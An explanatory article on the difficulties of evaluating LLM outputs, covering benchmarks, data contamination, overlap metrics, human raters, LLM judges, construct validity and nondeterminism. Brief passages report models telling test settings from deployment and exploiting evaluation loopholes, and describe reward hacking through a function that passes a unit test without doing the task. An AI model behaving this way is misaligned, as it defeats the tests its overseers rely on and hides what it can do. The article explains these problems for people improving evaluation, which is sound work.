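# Why the outputs of large language models are harder to evaluate than those of conventional machine-learning models

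## How a conventional model is tested, and what changes with a language model

In machine learning, evaluation means measuring how well a model does the work it is meant to do. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Conventional models, which were the norm for most of the field's history, are each trained for one fixed task, such as marking an email as spam or estimating whether a borrower will repay. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. The standard way of testing models was developed for conventional ones, and it depends on conditions that LLMs mostly fail to meet.

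### Ten thousand loans

A lender might want to predict which borrowers will default. It has records of past loans, each containing what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, debts, years in work) and a label for the outcome, either repaid or defaulted. The lender's analysts use most of these records to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into fixed categories. They keep 10,000 records out of training as a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the model's error. They do this because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, which doesn't help it predict whether a new applicant will repay.

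The labels serve as the ground truth, the answers that everyone accepts as correct. Here they are easy to obtain and reliable, because the lender already has records of who repaid.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 borrowers defaulted. The classifier flags 800 borrowers as likely to default. Of those, 500 defaulted and 300 did not. It misses the other 500 who defaulted and correctly passes the remaining 8,700. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is (500 + 8,700) / 10,000, or 92%.

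That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a "model" that predicts repayment for every applicant would score 90% and catch no defaults. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which 5% of medical notes record a condition and a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Analysts therefore also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged loans that really defaulted, 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of real defaults that the model flagged, 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. A lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan will care most about recall, and can usually raise it by flagging more loans, with some loss of precision.

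The 92% also carries some luck, because a different 10,000 borrowers would have produced a slightly different figure. To estimate how much luck, give each case a 1 if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The standard deviation of those scores is √(0.92 × 0.08), about 0.27. Dividing by the square root of the number of cases, which is 100, gives a standard error of 0.0027. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 0.5 percentage points, so it runs from roughly 91.5% to 92.5%. If analysts repeated the whole exercise many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. (Recall is shakier. It depends on only the 1,000 defaults, and its interval is about plus or minus 3 points.)

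All of this fits in a spreadsheet, and it works because the lender can take several things for granted:

- The model has one task, and the lender knows what it is.
- The possible outputs form a short list fixed in advance, in this case "default" and "repay".
- Every test case has a correct label.
- The test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use.
- The same input always produces the same output.

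The condition about the source matters most. The half-point interval accounts only for chance in drawing these borrowers from a given population. If a recession changes the population, the model's real accuracy changes too, but the interval from the old test stays just as narrow. Such a change between the test cases and the cases in use is usually called distribution shift.

### What an LLM does to these conditions

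Now let the same lender build an assistant on an LLM. It answers applicants' questions, summarises their files and drafts refusal letters.

An LLM builds its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text it receives, called the prompt, includes the user's message and any standing instructions from the developer. The prompt can set the task without any further training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). GPT-3, an early LLM from 2020, was tested on many tasks just by changing the prompt, and the prompt's wording affected its scores. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and 71.2% with some, using the same weights.

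Because its task depends on the prompt, a language model has no single task to be tested on, and it is also less clear what is being tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and warns against testing with multiple choice alone. A score therefore applies to a model combined with a particular way of prompting it. When the lender's developers rewrite a standing instruction, they have, strictly speaking, a new system to test.

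A language model also lacks a short list of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100 possible 100-token replies, a number with about 470 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to list. Many different refusal letters would be acceptable, so there is no single label to check a draft against. The lender may also get a different letter from the same input, because an LLM usually picks its tokens partly at random.

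The lender trained and tested its classifier itself, for its own purpose. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, point out that one general-purpose model now supports a wide range of applications, and that the people who choose it for an application (product managers, developers, designers) are usually not the people who built it. A lender that adopts such a model knows how it will use the model but had no part in the training, while the builder has the resources to test but doesn't know the uses.

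The builder can publish a score on a benchmark, a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Often a benchmark is not a held-out test set, though it looks like one. The lender could be sure that its 10,000 loans stayed out of training because its own analysts put them aside. LLM developers train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions also circulate. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), after rounds of crawling, cleaning and synthesis, it is hard to guarantee that the training data contains neither the questions nor close variants of them. Their presence in the training data is called data contamination. One way to look for it is to use questions with known dates. Türkoğlu describes LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark built from dated contest problems. Some models' scores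 dropped sharply on problems published after the models' release or the end of their training data, as one would expect if the older problems had been in that data.

Keeping the questions secret makes the test held-out again, but it does not make the questions resemble what the lender's applicants will ask. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme begins with models that handle images as well as text.

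Confidence intervals for benchmark scores also need more care. NIST's *New Report*, issued in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. People choosing a model almost always want to know its generalized accuracy, which has a wider interval because chance affects which questions are in the set. Using 22 LLMs, NIST showed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. By the formula used for the loans, a score of 92% on a benchmark of 200 questions has an interval of about plus or minus 3.8 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between models on public rankings. Even that interval holds only if the wider universe consists of questions like those in the benchmark.

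This method is even harder to apply to an agent, which is an LLM that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The lender's version might pull a credit file, email the applicant for a payslip and then write a decision into the loan database. Each step changes what the agent faces next, so nobody can fix the full list of test inputs in advance. The tester has to build a setting for the agent to act in, and that setting affects the result. For this reason, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, leaves agent testing largely outside its guidance on benchmarks. It lists agent reliability, the design of the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the test runs) as additional problems. An agent's errors are also not comparable with one another. Princeton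 University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database each count as one failure under standard accuracy.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic can reasonably argue that most of these problems are old ones on a larger scale. McKinney and colleagues, writing for clinicians who have to run such tests, remark that evaluating LLMs "often returns to familiar items": the research question, the suitability of the reference standard, and whether the study has enough cases. NIST's draft testing framework, circulated in August 2026, covers statistical models, LLMs and agents. Open-ended output also predates general-purpose models. Liao and Xiao observe that researchers were already struggling to score machine translation and automatic summaries well before those models existed.

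Conventional models did not always meet the conditions on the lender's list. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a recent case involving classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier took its inputs from the internal activity of an LLM but was itself a logistic regression, a very conventional kind of model. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random malicious case above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.997 on held-out cases from the same datasets as the training cases, but 0.912 when entire datasets were held out. It misranked about 3 pairs in 1,000 in the first test and 88 in the second. The first score was inflated because the classifier had learned the quirks of particular datasets.

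Alex D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google had already described a subtler failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. For example, two loan classifiers could both be 92% accurate, with one relying mainly on income and the other on postcode. The test can't distinguish them, but their accuracy might diverge if house prices slump.

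To see how common this was, the researchers trained fifty image classifiers that were identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point and the order of its training data. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.1 points, but the spread rose to as much as 2.4 points on deliberately corrupted images. Average accuracy on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, was 25.9%. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report the same pattern in medicine. The seed affected how well eye-disease models performed with a new type of camera and how skin-condition models performed across skin types, although their overall scores barely changed. The 2020 paper also describes a skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink marks in the photographs, a flaw that a held-out set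 with the same marks would never expose.

A held-out score never guaranteed a model's later performance, but the statistics used to test conventional models still apply to language models. If the lender asks an LLM only to answer "default" or "repay", it can score the answers on the same 10,000 loans with the same formulas, as long as it also checks whether those loans were in the LLM's training data and repeats the runs.

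*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much of the trouble with LLMs is of this older sort. It reanalyses a randomised trial in which LLMs named the correct medical condition in 95% of cases when given a complete description, written by doctors, in a single prompt. When participants used the LLMs as assistants, the figure was 34%, no better than for participants without one. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single prompts written by patients lowered the score from 95% to 83%, and moving to a back-and-forth conversation lowered it to 64%. That 31-point drop is roughly distribution shift, and a better benchmark could capture it. The remaining 30 points were lost between the model's output and the person's decision, and Raman and colleagues argue that only studies of real users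 can measure that part. A loan officer can also ignore a conventional classifier's warning, but the officer only has to read one of two words, while a patient has to draw out, read and interpret a conversation. Raman and colleagues treat the split as a diagnostic approximation from one case study, and the exact numbers probably won't carry over to other settings.

The argument from degree is weaker when applied to remedies. D'Amour and Heller advise writing down everything an underspecified model must do beyond predicting well on held-out data, then running a stress test for each requirement. This is laborious but feasible for an eye-disease classifier, because someone can list the cameras and patient groups it must work with. It is much harder for a system that accepts any text and is used for purposes its makers never listed. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated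 Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This difficulty has no real precedent in the loan example, because the classifier receives a row of figures about a borrower, and nothing in that row shows whether the loan is real. A prompt often contains clues about whether the situation is real, and an LLM's behaviour can depend on them.

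## Scoring free text when many answers are acceptable

Because no single label fits a refusal letter, an analyst at the lender might instead write an example letter for each applicant and compare the model's draft with it. A good draft would almost never match the example word for word, so the analyst would need a way to tell whether two differently worded letters mean the same thing.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) use the term "Key Problem" for the difficulty of recognising when two texts are semantically equivalent, meaning that they express the same content. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a popular program for running benchmarks, describe three ways around the problem. Evaluators can restrict the possible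 answers so that a program can mark them, for instance by making every question multiple choice. They can use a formula or another model to estimate how close an output is to a reference answer already accepted as correct. They can also pay people to read the outputs.

Scoring a restricted set of answers takes little effort, but the restriction changes the task, because an applicant who asks why she was refused doesn't supply four options to choose from. The format also affects scores, as it did for safety, and can raise one model's score while lowering another's. Biderman and colleagues gave several older models the same school science questions in two common formats. One listed lettered options, and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with lettered options and 50.1% without them, while Falcon-7B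 scored 25.9% (about what guessing gives) and 40.2%. Mistral-7B therefore led by more than 46 points in the first format and about 10 in the second.

### Counting shared words

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation mostly settled on counting the words that an output shares with a human-written reference. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), BLEU had become the standard measure in translation research by 2010, and ROUGE in summarisation. Both count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE was designed around recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference. It combines the precision scores for runs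 of one to four words and penalises outputs that are too short.

Suppose the reference is "the drug reduced deaths".

| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug increased deaths | No | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| fewer treated patients died | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deaths reduced the drug | Nonsense | 4/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

The false sentence shares three of four words with the reference, and the true one shares none. In its basic form, BLEU gives all three outputs zero because none of them shares a run of three words with the reference. The analyst could add "fewer treated patients died" as a second reference, but that would correct the score only for that sentence, not for the next paraphrase. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a longer example about the Apollo 11 mission, in which a false answer that reuses the reference's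 phrases outscores a true one that uses synonyms.

Longer answers are even harder to score. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses 1,853 questions about 14 books, each with two reference answers written independently by two LLMs. A third LLM graded the references without being told which model had written them, and both sets averaged 91.4 out of 100. Yet the two references for the same question had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.20 against each other. The paper's own question-answering system scored 0.16 against the references, although an LLM judge found 83% of its answers consistent with them. A mixture of good and bad answers therefore scored only 0.04 lower than a pair of good ones, which makes it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones by their ROUGE-L scores.

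*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 200 short answers to real search queries. ROUGE's agreement with people was 0.142, against 0.723 for the LLM judge. The gap in ordinary use is probably smaller, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods conflicted. A poor measure can also distort later evaluations that rely on it. In the same paper, one method for detecting false answers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.852 when ROUGE was used to label which answers were false, but 0.584, not far above chance, when an LLM judge was used instead.

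Word overlap does work for some tasks. *ListQA* (2026) covers questions whose answers are lists of short facts. A rule that accepted a list item when its ROUGE-1 score reached 0.5 agreed with human graders 89.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% for an LLM judge. In *CUS-QA* (2025), overlap measures ranked whole systems much as people did on text questions (correlations above 0.85), probably because many of the answers were names, which are hard to paraphrase. More surprisingly, in *BenGER* (2026), BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 answers to German legal problems. The graders used the same reference solutions as the formulas, which accounts for some of the correlation, and a correct legal answer can hardly avoid the field's fixed vocabulary.

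Some measures try to compare meaning rather than words, by turning each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its content. On the German answers, these measures did worse than counting words, and one had a correlation of 0.32.

Reiter also objects to any comparison with a human-written reference, because LLM outputs are now sometimes better than what the human wrote. When they are, differing from the reference is not a fault.

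### Asking people

Human judgement is the usual standard for checking automatic methods, so its quality matters. Evaluators typically ask raters to score an output on a scale (say, clarity from 1 to 5) or to choose the better of two outputs. Reiter sees a shift towards asking knowledgeable people to mark specific errors in a text. LLM outputs are nearly always fluent, so general ratings are a weaker guide to accuracy or omissions than they once were. Some paid online raters have also used an LLM to do the rating for them.

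*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful pairwise studies. 149 practising US physicians compared answers to questions that other physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, each with two answers in random order, without knowing which system had produced which. They rated each pair on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

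Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality. That is harder to interpret than it looks, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the raters agree only as often as expected by chance.

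Suppose two loan officers read the same 100 refusal letters and each passes 80. They both pass 68, both fail 8 and split on the other 24, so they agree on 76%. By chance, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Most of their agreement arises because both pass most letters.

The physicians' figures were in this range. Feng and colleagues used a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, and it was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. By contrast, the annotators in *The Illusion of Progress*, who only had to say whether a short answer was factually correct, reached 0.80. How well people agree seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to judge.

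Free text is hard to score partly because qualified people weigh the same virtues differently. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice. One psychologist praised an answer for being short, since a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry over too much information. Another praised a different answer for being thorough. Both preferences are reasonable. The psychologists agreed with one another 72% of the time and the dietitians 75%.

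Human raters also favor longer answers. In the physicians' study, every system did better than its rivals on accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. A longer answer may be more complete, but it's less obvious why it should be more accurate.

### Standards that change during grading

Agreement statistics assume that each rater has a settled standard, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that raters often work out theirs while grading.

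EvalGen is a tool that suggests criteria for judging an LLM's outputs and writes several automatic checks for each criterion, either as program code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user gives some of the outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades. In a study by EvalGen's developers, nine practitioners who had built LLM products tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The default task was to judge a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

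The participants' criteria changed in two ways, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. Others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output in which some entity wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. A separate problem was that another participant, trying to be consistent with earlier strict grades, twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable.

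Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' standards would have settled with more time. The participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays. Still, nine people working on one task for less than an hour is thin evidence, and their standards might have settled if they had continued.

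In the loan example, borrowers repaid or defaulted whether or not anyone was building a classifier, so the ground truth existed before the evaluation. With refusal letters, the loan officers partly create the ground truth by reading drafts. Their standard may have changed enough by the thousandth letter that they need to regrade the first hundred.

### Asking another model

Reading everything is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly give the job to an LLM judge, an LLM that grades the outputs of a model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the method. In the pairwise version it works like this:

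1. A program puts the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and grading instructions into one prompt.
2. The judge writes a short explanation and a verdict (A, B or tie) in a fixed format that the program can read.
3. The program repeats the request with the answers in the opposite order, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times.
4. Over many questions, the wins add up to a win rate for each model.

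Alternatively, the judge can give a single answer a score, or compare it with a reference.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best judge at the time, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also tested judges for bias. When they showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. They tested the effect of length by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to conclude that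 the models favored their own answers.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including an elementary problem that it could solve when asked directly. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently misled it. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

Those judges are long obsolete. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured order bias as how far one position's win rate was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, scoring 0.992 for giving the same verdicts when asked again. A judge that always picked the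 first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone is not evidence of good judgement.

Findings conflict somewhat on whether judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most judges still preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The second result comes partly from pairs in which one answer is a padded or truncated version of the other, which isolates length better than a correlation across ordinary answers. It's probably too early to say that length bias has gone.

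Norman and colleagues mainly criticise how evaluators report agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, the judge with the best kappa matched people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because with three equally common labels (A, B and tie) an agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the cases that people called a tie. This suggests that the judges are poor at recognising when two answers are equally good.

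On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.875. Weaker judges fell well behind, with the lowest at 0.27. (Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so some judges might do better in normal use.)

### LLM judges against specialists

A model that agrees with ordinary users about which chatbot reply is nicer may not agree with specialists. Szymanski and colleagues tested this by writing 25 questions each in dietetics and psychology, generating a pair of answers to each question, and having GPT-4 judge the same pairs as dietitians and psychologists. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the specialists agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with each group by four points, which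 is equivalent to one question out of 25. By the formula from the loan example, a score of 64% on 25 questions has an interval of about plus or minus 19 points, so these percentages are rough.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. The dietitians looked for claims that could hurt someone, such as misleading advice on diabetes and carbohydrates. The psychologists objected to an answer that came close to diagnosing the reader from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to overlook such problems and favour answers that were detailed and followed the instructions. It also often equated "clear" with comprehensive, while the specialists took the word to mean short and easy to follow.

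Feng and colleagues repeated the exercise with much newer judges, giving Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the same pairs that the physicians had seen. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence's tool was best, but ranked the others differently. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and about half the physicians had accounts with it, although its tool also came first among those who didn't. Agreement with the physicians' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones), averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly although the physicians had put them last. Combining the three judges into a jury gave −0.07.

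These numbers are crude because four systems make only six pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers tau by a third. The physicians themselves could barely separate Claude from Gemini on accuracy. But they placed GPT-5.5 clearly last, so the crudeness of the numbers doesn't explain its rating of its own answers. A lender that used one model both to write its letters and to grade them could make the same error.

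Omissions are particularly hard for judges. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could detect important omissions in answers to patients' questions. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. Even when judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. None of the three judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a better one might do better. But an omission, unlike a false statement,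 does not appear in the text, so detecting it requires knowing what a good clinician would have included.

Other medical evidence is more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, though agreement varies widely with the task, grading instructions and model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites high agreement on summaries of clinical notes, but also a multicentre study in which more than 400 physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting factual gaps may be bad at assessing safety. That seems right, and it means that an LLM judge can reduce human grading to a sample but not eliminate it. Yet in 13 of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review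 of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), no human expert checked the judge.

### Whether the score measures the right thing

Even if the lender finds a judge that agrees with its loan officers about which letters are clear, it still doesn't know whether applicants understand the letters that score well. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so researchers have to argue that a questionnaire measures it.

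*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well LLM benchmarks support the claims based on them. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They traced each one from the phenomenon it was meant to measure, such as multi-step reasoning, to the task standing in for it, such as school word problems, and then to the scoring rule and the final claim about models. They found weaknesses in these steps in almost every article. Only 78.2% defined the phenomenon, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is typical of "harmlessness" benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity.

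Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and LLM judges in 17.1%. These figures show the Key Problem, because much of the field has measured what it could mark automatically. Such measurements can be a good proxy, but they can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle large ones.

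Researchers can test the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Benchmarks that measure the same quality should produce similar rankings, and benchmarks that measure different qualities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

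Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model. But models' rankings on BBQ correlated more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other tests of bias, so a developer could improve its published bias score just by making its model better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations between tests may only mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things. Even in that case, it is misleading to report a single number as a measure of bias.

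### Results that a program can check

Much of this difficulty disappears when a program can check the result. Biderman and colleagues call such a program a practical verifier and say one rarely exists, but verifiers are fairly common in programming and mathematics.

Suppose the lender asks an LLM to write a function that calculates the monthly repayment on a loan. A tester writes unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. For example, a loan of 12,000 over 12 months at zero interest should give 1,000. Two functions can look different and both pass, because the tests check only the results. The tester can score thousands of attempts this way and report an accuracy and a confidence interval, as the lender did for its classifier.

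Mathematical proofs allow an even stricter check. If the LLM writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so no rater has to judge the proof. The result holds for every case the theorem covers, while unit tests check only the inputs that someone thought to try.

That limit on unit tests matters more when the model being tested can exploit it. A function that returned 1,000 for every loan would pass the test above. Reiter lists reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. More tests, and tests hidden from the model, make reward hacking harder. Tests of the output also don't show whether another programmer could maintain the code, or whether it exposes customers' data, unless someone writes a separate check.

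A proof checker has a different limitation. It confirms the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. If the lender defines a reason as any text in a certain field, it could correctly prove that its software never sends a refusal letter without a reason, even if every letter gives the reason as "see above".

Shankar and colleagues saw a small example of this with the tweets in their study. Two participants wanted to check that the model had not extracted hashtags, and both got the same code, which looked for the # character. One accepted "Nike" as an entity taken from #Nike as long as the symbol was gone, so the check matched that participant's grades. The other didn't want Nike extracted at all, and further grading would not have made the code right for that participant.

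## Why the same model gives different answers to the same question

An LLM's output can change from one run to the next, or when a developer alters only the spacing of the instructions. A tester who approves one refusal letter has therefore learned fairly little about the next one.

### How an LLM picks each word

At each step, an LLM computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

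p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure is called sampling.

Suppose a model writing a letter has produced "We are unable to", and only three tokens are plausible next: "approve" with a score of 2, "offer" with 1 and "accept" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "approve" rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. "Temperature zero", or greedy decoding, means always taking the token with the highest score. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so choosing "offer" instead of "approve" may change the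 rest of the letter.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature zero to reduce noise unless the product will also run at that temperature. For example, a model's chance of being right might range evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The expected score stays at 50%, but it is no more precise than the score from a single run at temperature 1, because it now depends more on which questions were chosen. Averaging repeated runs no longer makes it more precise either. If the chances range from 1/3 to 1 instead, temperature zero also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, an improvement that users at temperature 1 would not get.

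### Different outputs at temperature zero

Even setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

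The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each number, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of the additions varies because the software divides them up differently depending on the size of the batch. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but when LLMs generate text, the same multiplication on the same data gives the same result, to the last bit, however often the chip repeats it. The lender's prompt may get slightly different scores at a busy hour than at a quiet one because the batch sizes differ.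 This rarely matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text then follows from that token.

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But it ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

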